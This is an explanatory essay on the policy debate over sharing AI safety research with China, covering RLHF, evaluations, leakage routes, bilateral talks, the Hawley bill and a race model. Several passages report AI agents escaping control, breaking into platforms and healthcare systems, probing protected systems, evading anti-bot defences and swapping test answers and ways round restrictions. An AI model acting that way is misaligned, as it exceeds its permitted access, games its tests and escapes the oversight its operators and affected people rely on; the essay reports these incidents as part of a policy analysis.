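# Sharing AI safety research with China and the risk of technology leakage

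## What is shared, by what routes, and what could leak

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence systems behave as intended or to find out whether they are dangerous. The United States and China make the world's most powerful AI models, and observers see China as slightly behind (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Scientists in the two countries read each other's safety papers and sometimes write them together. The two governments have discussed AI risks in official meetings since 2024, and in November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models.

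Such exchanges are disputed because a method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable or more useful to an army. Some critics would therefore withhold safety research from China. Others would share it, arguing that most of it is already public or that its spread makes everyone safer. A third group would share research on some subjects and withhold the rest. Much depends on which research is at issue, since the label "safety" covers work that has little in common beyond its purpose.

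### The research

Developers use alignment methods to make a model behave as they want. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. After its first round of training, a language model only continues text. In RLHF, people repeatedly mark the better of two answers from the model. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. If answers A and B score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)), so equal scores give 50 per cent and a two-point lead gives about 88. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The resulting model follows instructions and declines some requests. Commercial developers want the first property at least as much as safety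 researchers want the second, which is why RLHF comes up in nearly every argument about leakage.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Researchers search the very long lists of numbers that make up its internal computation for patterns that correspond to a concept or a step of reasoning. They then strengthen or suppress a pattern and check whether the output changes as they predicted. They hope to catch a model whose answers look harmless but whose internal computation shows signs that it isn't.

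A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Testers might have a model attack a practice computer network and record how far it gets. A low score can mean that the model lacks the skill or just that the testers ran the test badly. Serious evaluations therefore include elicitation, which means trying to get the model's best performance through techniques such as better instructions, software tools, repeated attempts, and sometimes extra training on the task.

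Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or its hardware by technical means, without trusting whoever makes the claim. If two governments agreed to limit the computing power used for a single model, each would want evidence from the other's data centres, perhaps from tamper-resistant records on the chips. No such agreement exists, and much of the field consists of designs for hypothetical treaties.

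Written safety procedures contain the least engineering detail. They specify who tests a model, which results should stop a release, and whom staff must alert when something goes wrong. Anthropic, an American developer, publishes its version as the Responsible Scaling Policy.

### The routes

Most safety research that reaches China does so through open publication. Papers, code and developers' reports on their own models are available to anyone with an internet connection. So are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can study the results of a model's alignment training or remove its refusals through further training. Chinese companies release many of their strongest models this way, so people outside China can study and modify those too.

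Co-authorship transfers less material, but it can transfer tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to write down. People who run experiments together learn from each other, for example, which settings tend to fail or how to tell early that a training run has gone wrong. Published papers usually leave most of this out.

Meetings are another route. Track II dialogues are unofficial talks between private citizens of different countries, and Track 1.5 dialogues also include some officials. Participants mainly talk, and the organisers can steer the conversation through the agenda. Official talks between governments have so far had even less technical content. They have produced agreed wording and, since September 2026, a plan for a means of contact.

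In joint testing, evaluators from both countries would test the same model together, or run the same test separately and compare results. American and British government institutes did this in 2024 with a model from Anthropic. Washington and Beijing have so far gone no further than expecting to exchange testing practices, so nothing is shared this way yet. If joint testing began, each side would learn a great deal from seeing the other's tools and methods in use. The volume of material shared is therefore a poor guide to risk, because participants would generally learn the least unpublished information from the routes that carry the most material.

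Abilities can also leak without any exchange, through distillation, which is the training of one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. This requires only access to the rival's model, which an ordinary customer account may provide. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September 2026 three US government agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of this kind. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The agencies added that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

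### Know-how and disclosure

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) examines what could go wrong when AI safety is discussed in unofficial US–China dialogues. Guest and Williams, who both worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, distinguish two harms that critics of such meetings often treat as one.

They call one of these harms proliferation: spreading information about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities. "Dual-use" covers anything that can serve both civilian and military ends, or both helpful and harmful ones. A plainer name is know-how leak, and RLHF is their example. If an American engineer explains an unpublished refinement of the method to Chinese colleagues, their model becomes less likely to misbehave. It also becomes easier to steer, which makes it more useful to any operator, including one who wants code for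 a cyberattack.

Guest and Williams list several reasons for concern. A rival could turn the better system into a weapon or use it to gain an economic advantage. Accidents could also become more likely, because competitors have more reason to cut corners on safety when the gap between them narrows, and because each additional actor able to build a powerful system might be careless. This accident risk does not depend on Chinese hostility and would apply, though more weakly, to sharing the same refinement with a friendly country.

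The other harm is capability disclosure, which means revealing, against a government's wishes, how capable or vulnerable its country's systems are, but not how to build them. For example, a participant in a dialogue might describe the research areas her company is investing in, and a well-informed listener could infer what its models can already do. Guest and Williams think some participants may disclose such information deliberately because they believe candour builds trust, while others may find that they cannot discuss a subject properly without giving something away.

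A disclosure counts as a leak only if the government did not want it. States sometimes deliberately publish facts about their own forces, for instance under arms control agreements, and Guest and Williams point to historical cases in which this steadied relations. Such a release is not a leak, even if disclosing the same facts against the government's wishes would be.

They give three reasons why unintended disclosure can do harm. First, it shows rivals what to counter. If one country is known to excel at AI-assisted cyber defence, others may invest heavily in more sophisticated attacks, or plan to compete by means that avoid computer networks. Second, it can reveal weak points, such as unreliable AI systems in a power grid, which an adversary would then know to target. Third, it removes uncertainty that might have made a rival government hold back, so that government may act more boldly.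 This third reason applies only when the truth is less frightening than what the rival had guessed. If a country's systems are better than its rivals suppose, letting them find out might deter them more.

It is less clear whether disclosure also speeds up the race to build stronger AI. Guest and Williams compare two mathematical models of such races. In one, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, more disclosure makes the race more dangerous. In a later one, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, more disclosure increases the danger only when a small lead in performance makes a developer much more likely to finish first. Both models treat developers as coherent actors that maximise expected utility, which is a strong assumption for companies whose staff and boards often disagree. The brief therefore bases its case against disclosure mainly on national security.

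An exchange can produce one harm without the other. Explaining a training method may pass on know-how but reveal almost nothing about how good the speaker's best model is, while a table of test scores does the opposite. Guest and Williams use this distinction to list lower-risk topics for dialogues, most of them about governance. They don't consider espionage against people who travel to the meetings, or how much leakage would be worth accepting in return for fewer accidents.

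### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. The American side raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its technology sector.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, would make decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. It was the first agreement of its kind between the two countries and followed months of reported resistance, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024). Each government could make this commitment about its own conduct without sharing any technical methods.

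Accounts differ on what the US and China agreed when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported during the visit that the two countries had agreed to establish shared guardrails for advanced models. On the flight home, Trump confirmed only that guardrails had been on the agenda, which The Next Web (2026) read as more a procedural signal than a policy announcement. According to Lim and Kok, the leaders discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. The more modest accounts fit later events better, because the two sides were still setting up that dialogue in September.

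On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. He told reporters afterwards that the dialogue now existed, and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Trump and Xi endorsed both ideas in Washington days later. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the leaders agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to a "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House described the outcome in similar terms but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and said that Xi had agreed to the wording. The Americans therefore call the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S.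 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

The incident channel still lacked basic definitions when the leaders prepared to meet again. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that agreed contacts and a classification of incidents could help both sides establish facts early in a crisis, even without strategic trust. Earlier direct lines have not always worked. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their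 Chinese counterparts.

The channel also carries some risk of disclosure. In July 2026 a swarm of about 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, run by the American developer OpenAI, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. If the target had been a Chinese network, a useful warning to Beijing would have had to describe what the agents could do and how they had escaped control. A warning without those details might not have persuaded anyone that the attack was unintended.

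Bessent went further on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the two sides expected to share "best practices" for assessing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in control of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Sharing testing practices would involve more technical knowledge than setting up a telephone line, but Bessent did not say whether he meant general procedures or the tests themselves.

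Six days later the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to a report by the state news agency Xinhua, carried in Global Times (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese readout also included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but the meeting brought no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

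Bessent gave a more specific version to the broadcaster CNBC, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints his words beside Xinhua's account, in which Xi calls for human control of AI in general but mentions no military commitment. If both governments stand by Bessent's version, it extends the Lima understanding well beyond nuclear weapons. Until Beijing confirms the military commitment, it is safer to treat it as Bessent's account of the talks and to read Xi's statement as a general principle.

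When Trump returned, the White House's fact sheet on the trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026), opened with the money he had secured. At a press conference the same day, 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. By the next day nobody had explained what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In Shenzhen he had told the other APEC leaders that the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The two statements are compatible if he means a deal between the two countries and no wider regime. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, gave a similar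 reading in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), saying that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage the risks jointly while it keeps its technological lead.

Neither Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen meeting nor Trump's remarks afterwards mention the exchange of testing practices that Bessent had announced. The exchange remains an expectation, with no published list of topics and no institutions named to carry it out. The two presidents could next meet at the G20 summit, which the United States hosts in Miami in December 2026. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow quoted in The Straits Times, considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Small exchanges on testing or incidents are more likely, and officials will have to settle their terms subject by subject.

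Researchers on both sides already read each other's papers and download each other's open models, and companies on each side can query many of the other's closed models. The risk of any such exchange is therefore what a Chinese laboratory, ministry or army would gain from it that it could not get otherwise.

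## The case for withholding safety research from China

The argument for withholding safety research rests on relative gain, which is when an advance helps a rival more than it helps oneself. Suppose an exchange reduced the risk of failure equally in American and Chinese models, but taught Chinese engineers more than American ones. Anyone concerned only with accidents would welcome the exchange. But it would also narrow the American lead, so people who expect the two countries to compete for military and economic power might refuse it.

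### The premises

The case for withholding safety research depends on the United States having a lead to protect. At a congressional hearing in June 2026, the Republican senator Tim Scott said the United States must not let China "gain a technological edge". His colleague Jim Banks said the leading nation would "command the high ground in military power", according to *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026). The lead in safety research may be wider than the lead in models. The United States "quite clearly leads" in technical safety, according to *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank RAND. If so, exchanging methods would give China more knowledge than the United States received. Critics reply that the gap in models is now small. Even *Red Lines* (2026), a report that treats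 Chinese AI as a serious threat, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems.

Safety methods can also make a model more useful. RAND points out that RLHF can train a model to repeat Communist Party ideology just as well as to respect freedom and equality. Developers could turn a test of a model's hacking skill into training material for hacking. In a few cases, discoveries in interpretability have inspired more efficient model designs, which would particularly help Chinese developers who can't buy advanced chips. Supporters of sharing answer that Chinese developers already use the best-known of these methods, because the inventors published them.

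A Chinese researcher with no interest in weapons might still have to hand over what she learned to the state. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in June 2026 that a Chinese company anywhere in the world is "subject to the CCP's national security laws" (House Select Committee on China, 2026). He was talking about chips, but the premise applies equally to knowledge. If it is right, Americans cannot make a technical exchange safe by choosing trustworthy partners. The usual reply is that the state's power to compel disclosure makes no difference for published research, because the Chinese military can already read it.

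Washington can block chip sales and a company can close a customer's account, but neither can take back a method that an engineer has already learned. In *Cooperate or Compete?* (Force Distance Times, 2024), Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, cite the reactor maker Westinghouse as a warning. A 2006 agreement put the company's AP1000 reactor at the core of China's nuclear programme. Over the next decade, they write, entities tied to the Chinese government stole Westinghouse's designs, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. The comparison is loose, because Westinghouse was selling reactors rather than exchanging safety methods, and theft can happen without any cooperation.

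RAND itself raises the main objection to this premise, which is that skilled Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same methods eventually, so withholding them may only cause a delay. It answers that a lead of even a few months could be important if progress at the leading laboratories became much faster. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reports that American companies have begun to use their best models to help train the next ones, and that some experts think the first to master this could gain a lead that others could not close.

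Some leakage might still be acceptable if sharing safety research made Chinese AI much safer, but de la Bruyère and Picarsic doubt that it would. They expect Beijing to use any partnership to acquire foreign technology while breaking the agreements it signs. Chinese developers' record on safety is uneven. Only five of the ten leading developers reported safety test results alongside any release over the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). That is weak evidence of carelessness, since a company can test a model without publishing the results.

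Better safety methods could increase the total danger. RAND compares them to seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage people to drive faster. If a method halved the accidents per system but led the Chinese army to use three times as many systems, accidents would rise by half. American policymakers similarly feared that sharing a technology for controlling the launch of nuclear weapons with Pakistan would lead it to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Against the claim that Beijing doesn't care about safety, the Democratic congressman James Walkinshaw says that the Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*).

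If these premises hold, sharing research risks a permanent loss for a benefit that depends on Chinese conduct, which Americans can't easily check. An official who accepted them could oppose an exchange even if she thought a harmful leak unlikely. But the argument is weak when a method is already public or helps only with safety.

### Who holds this view

De la Bruyère and Picarsic object to cooperation with China on AI safety itself. They wrote in March 2024, before the US and Chinese governments had held any talks on AI, and said that cooperation "should be earned, not assumed", which leaves room for it if Beijing's conduct changes. Few prominent critics have publicly gone as far, though the view may be more common inside the US government. According to the Los Angeles Times, President Trump's team was still divided in September 2026 over whether to negotiate with China at all.

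They also predicted that Beijing would offer safety cooperation in return for looser restrictions on technology. China complained about American technology restrictions at the Geneva talks two months later, which partly supports this prediction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another Washington think tank, urges the government to reject any trade of "chips for safety". Washington has so far kept the two subjects separate. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that chip controls were not part of the New York talks in September 2026.

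Most congressional critics worry more about the transfer of technology than about the sharing of safety research. According to Quaggin, Moolenaar told a hearing that China will "buy what they can, and steal what they cannot". In November 2026 he and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, published an investigation with 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal systems. They also complained of distillation, as the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* does. A summary of their report in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak mentions no objection to sharing safety research. The closest they come is calling for scrutiny of American companies that sell training data to Chinese laboratories, because such data can include the human judgements that RLHF requires.

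Moolenaar has also treated safety testing as a way to compete with China. In May 2025 he and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to expand the US AI Safety Institute's work to address threats from Chinese AI, according to ANI's *US lawmakers urge AI Safety Institute to counter China's growing AI threat* (2025). It would be awkward for an institute with that task to work with Chinese evaluators, although the request was not a ban on sharing its tests.

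Other sceptics distrust agreements with Beijing more than they fear a leak. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, argued against relying on Chinese commitments to slow development because "we don't have trust and we can't verify", in remarks quoted in the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). A one-off exchange of testing methods requires no promise about future behaviour, so verification matters less there than when the United States shares a method on condition that Chinese developers use it only for safety.

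Before a Trump–Xi summit, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, expected that Beijing would "not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* still recommends a narrow dialogue, combined with maximum pressure through export controls. He later said that talks could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. RAND likewise makes much of the argument for withholding research without fully accepting the conclusion. It would avoid most technical cooperation but would discuss risk management and incident reporting.

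### The Hawley bill

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill with the broadest version of this position on 29 January 2025, days after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek shook American technology stocks. In his office's announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), he said he wanted to cut China off "from American ingenuity". The announcement concerned economic superiority and American money and data in Chinese AI. The bill would also restrict safety research, which the announcement did not mention.

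The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* would prohibit Americans from intentionally conducting AI research or development in China or with a Chinese "entity of concern", which includes the government, the army, and every university, research institution and company organised under Chinese law. Americans also could not work with Chinese nationals employed by these bodies, or transfer "information relating to research" on AI to these bodies or receive it from them. The bill would also ban trade with China in AI technology and intellectual property, and investment in some Chinese AI companies.

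The bill would let courts fine a company or university up to $100 million for breaking the research rules, and an individual up to $1 million. Offenders would also lose their federal contracts and grants and be barred from federal financial assistance for five years, which could hurt many American universities more than the fine. The government could also sue for three times the damage it suffered. Breaches of the trade ban would carry the criminal penalties of existing export-control law. Research offences would become possible grounds for deportation, including for permanent residents, whom the bill defines as "United States persons".

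The bill contains no exemption for safety research. It defines research as systematic study aimed at fuller knowledge or understanding of a subject, which covers interpretability and evaluation as well as work on stronger models. The ban on technology exports is slightly narrower because it covers only things that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, so someone might argue that it excludes a verification tool with no other use. The research clauses contain no such test, so an American who ran safety experiments with colleagues at Tsinghua University would break the law even if the results could not improve any model.

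The bill is less clear about published research. Some clauses cover only information that goes "directly" to China, which might allow papers posted publicly online, but the bill doesn't explicitly exempt published work. The Berkeley researchers Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, read the export ban as applying even when a Chinese organisation downloads code that an American has made public. They point out that American policy has traditionally exempted fundamental research from export controls. They also say the bill defines AI so broadly that it covers all software.

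The relative-gain argument does not support the ban on receiving research, because a worry that China learns more than the United States does is no reason to refuse Chinese safety findings. Americans might lose much by refusing them. Gupta and Reddie found that 19 per cent of American AI publications had a Chinese co-author, while only 10 per cent of Chinese ones had an American co-author. These figures cover AI research in general, but they suggest that a complete break would also disrupt a good deal of American work.

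Hawley was the bill's only sponsor, according to the bill-tracking service LegiScan (*Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, 2025). The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee on the day he introduced it. Another tracker, PolicyRisk, still listed it as "Introduced" at the end of August 2026 (*Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

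### The same suspicion in China

Chinese officials and state media also have reasons to distrust an exchange, though they worry more about containment than about losing safety methods. Before the September 2026 talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety discussions could become another attempt to hold back China's technological rise, according to The Korea Times. Washington had already justified blacklists and export controls on national security grounds, and an AI safety agreement could provide another justification. In July, Xi had called for AI to remain under human control while opposing "placing one country's security over that of others".

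China's security chief, Chen Yixin, voiced this suspicion more sharply that September. In an essay, he accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). He also warned that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political security and critical information infrastructure. The Los Angeles Times reported that he warned that week that runaway AI itself could threaten the Communist Party's control, and an American official told the newspaper that this reflected private thinking in Xi's government.

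Some American proposals have openly combined safety with containment. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay that called for cooperation with China on the pace of AI development. It also asked Washington to keep its restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to preserve the American lead. The Korea Times reported that the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Amodei may sincerely want both safety and an American lead, but a Chinese official has little reason to treat the two aims as separate when the same proposal contains both.

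Beijing also has reason to suspect that Washington would use talks to gather intelligence. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials have defended the dialogue partly because it offers Washington insight into China's "advances, risks and vulnerabilities". For an American audience, this counters the case for withholding, since the United States would learn something in return, but Chinese security officials would see it as disclosing China's capabilities. In Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts and the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Whatever Beijing's reason, those specialists could reveal less about Chinese models than the engineers who build them.

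## The case for sharing it

Advocates of sharing safety research with China make two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that an exchange can leak little, because most safety knowledge is already public. The second is that Americans are safer when Chinese developers know how to control their models, since a failure in China could do harm in the United States. A person can hold either view without the other. One official might expect some leakage and accept it in order to reduce accidents, while another might think a meeting would neither leak anything nor improve safety.

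### What an exchange could add

One argument for sharing safety research is that the risk of an exchange depends on what Chinese researchers could learn without it. If a method is already published, an American who explains it to a Chinese engineer gives away very little, however useful the method is. This is true even of RLHF, so the risk lies in sharing unpublished refinements and tacit knowledge.

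The same comparison also reduces the benefit of sharing. Chinese developers can't learn a new way to prevent accidents from a meeting that covers only published methods. Advocates who promise that an exchange will leak nothing and also make Chinese models much safer therefore have to explain how. Perhaps Chinese developers know the published methods but don't use them all, and talks might persuade some to start. Or perhaps some unpublished research helps with safety and little else, so a rival who learned it would gain hardly any advantage.

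A conference in Singapore in April 2025 developed this last idea. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Two of the eight members of the planning committee came from Tsinghua. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), describes "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would want to share widely out of self-interest, even with competitors. It gives the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but work together on safety information and standards. It argues that no company or country benefits when AI causes an accident or helps a criminal.

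Their candidates include some verification mechanisms, standards for managing risk, evaluations, and risk thresholds, which are test results that should make a developer stop or add safeguards. But they claim only that "certain safety advances" bring little competitive edge, so the document doesn't support a general exchange. The aircraft comparison also leaves out military use. Boeing loses little if Airbus learns how to prevent a crash, but an army might use a good test of a model's hacking skill for its own purposes. The contributors signed as individuals, so their support doesn't commit their employers to share anything.

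### Dangers that cross borders

The shared-danger argument is that a safety failure in one country can harm others. An AI agent that escapes control can cross borders, and so can a pathogen that someone designed with a model's help. In June 2026 agents run by OpenAI hacked into Australia's healthcare system and nearly reached private medical records, according to Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*. The company did not discover the breach until August and told the Australian government in September.

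The models that acted outside the intended limits of safety tests in 2026 included a Chinese one, Moonshot's Kimi-K3, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. Thorbecke's *Rogue Chinese AI really wants to go to the zoo* describes a group of agents on Tencent's cloud platform that were trying to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most visitors use. They tried to get past a Chinese map service's anti-bot protections and probed protected systems. The researchers who discovered them found no sign that the agents had reached any private system, and Tencent said the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models. The incident caused no known harm, but the same behaviour from a more capable agent with a more ambitious task could be serious.

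Some Chinese models already run inside American companies. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. If Alibaba's engineers learned to train a more reliable model, Airbnb's customers would benefit directly. Better training would do less to prevent deliberate misuse, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can modify it to stop refusing harmful requests. This argument is therefore stronger for sharing research that prevents accidents and hidden flaws than for sharing research meant to stop a terrorist from getting help with a weapon.

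For several years, scientists have made the general case for sharing safety research. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior researchers from China and the West, among them Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, the participants called AI safety a global public good, meaning that it benefits every country no matter who pays for it. Countries tend to spend too little on such goods because much of the benefit goes to others. The scientists therefore proposed international funds for research on safety and verification.

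*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that when many states can each take a dangerous step alone, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for all. Sharing can let one state's success benefit all of them instead. If a single state learns how to align powerful AI and tells the others, they will probably adopt its solution out of self-interest, since no government wants a system it can't control. The paper also treats sharing as a signal that a state wants to cooperate and avoid a race. That signal would be weak if the state shared only research that was already public.

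### Supporters in Washington and Beijing

On 18 September 2026, just before that month's Trump–Xi summit, Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera, Sara Jacobs and 26 other House Democrats wrote to the secretaries of state and the treasury. They argued that models trained in one part of the world can be misused in another, and that the United States and China are "vulnerable to the same AI risks". According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026), they wanted common red lines, a crisis channel and action against the spread of advanced AI to third parties. They also asked the administration to help American and Chinese researchers talk to each other about safety.

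Five days later Maria Cantwell and 16 other senators urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement. They wanted the talks to cover standards for developing and testing models, human control of autonomous systems, and technical means of verifying compliance, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They presented the agreement as a way to protect both safety and American leadership in AI. Negotiators could hardly agree on testing standards without describing some of their tests, but neither group of lawmakers explicitly asked for the transfer of unpublished methods.

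Robles and DiMolfetta reported that Representative Walkinshaw called in November for the dialogue to continue in the next Congress. He believes the Communist Party fears rogue agents as much as Americans do, which would give Beijing a reason to use what it learns rather than ignore it, as some critics expect. But Beijing could still use the methods for safety and military purposes at once, as other critics expect.

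Beijing has begun to describe the danger in similar terms. In September the Ministry of State Security publicised a case in which OpenAI agents took over a German programmers' wiki and used it to swap answers to test tasks and ways around their restrictions. The agents posted more than 10,000 messages. According to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website*, the ministry complained that the companies involved had noticed the activity within weeks but issued no specific public warning. The complaint embarrasses an American company, so propaganda may be part of the motive, but the complaint also implies that Beijing wants to hear about such incidents early.

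Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has one of the longest records among Chinese advocates of cooperation. She and the retired American general John Allen wrote an article on how the two countries could reduce the risks from AI, which Guest and Williams list among earlier proposals for dialogue. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, she defended open-source models, arguing that people find and fix problems more easily when they can see how a system works. Bengio, who was on the same panel, objected that openness also makes misuse easier. They disagreed about releasing models, which a government could restrict while still allowing safety methods to be shared.

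Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance told Channel 4 News that, without trust, people would not know after an accident whether a model had malfunctioned or a government had attacked. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, sees both powers moving towards a shared understanding of the risks, according to Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*. Their views still overlap only in part. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told the same reporters that Beijing treats AI more like electricity or the car than a "god-in-a-box". Officials who think this way may be keener to discuss hacking than the loss of control over superhuman machines.

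Some former American officials value talks for what they reveal about Chinese AI, a reason that has little to do with accidents. Chow reported that one of them, Jeannette Chu, the export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said a country that shuts itself out can't understand its rival's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. But Chinese participants can also learn from the talks, so the United States benefits only if it gives away less than it receives.

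### Could sharing sharpen the race?

Someone can accept that an AI accident in China would harm Americans and still oppose sharing safety research, because a narrower gap in AI capabilities may tempt both countries to cut corners on safety. Game theorists have tried to work out when this would increase the total danger.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that race to build the first powerful AI and are tempted to skimp on safety. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a more general model for two states. It gives the same results as the older model when the better performer always wins and both sides know each other's strength, a case simple enough to work by hand.

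The leader has research capability *x* and the follower has *y*, so the gap is *x* − *y*. Each state chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its technology works without a disaster. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is its capability minus *s*. The better performer wins, and only the winner uses the technology. A state gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *η* if its rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *η* (eta) is enmity, which is close to 0 between friends and reaches 1 when a state considers its rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

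If the leader wins with safety *s*, the follower's expected payoff is (1 − *η*)*s*. The follower would do better by winning with any safety above that figure, so it is willing to cut its safety almost that far. To stay ahead, the leader must keep *x* − *s* at least as high as *y* − (1 − *η*)*s*, so *s* can be no higher than (*x* − *y*)/*η*. The leader chooses that level, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

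If enmity is 0.8 and the gap is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, which leaves a 25 per cent chance of disaster. If an exchange then teaches the follower enough to halve the gap, the leader's safety falls to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and the chance of disaster rises to 62.5 per cent. With an enmity of only 0.3, the leader would choose complete safety at either gap. The numbers are arbitrary, but they show how a leak could make the leader itself more dangerous without changing its knowledge or intentions.

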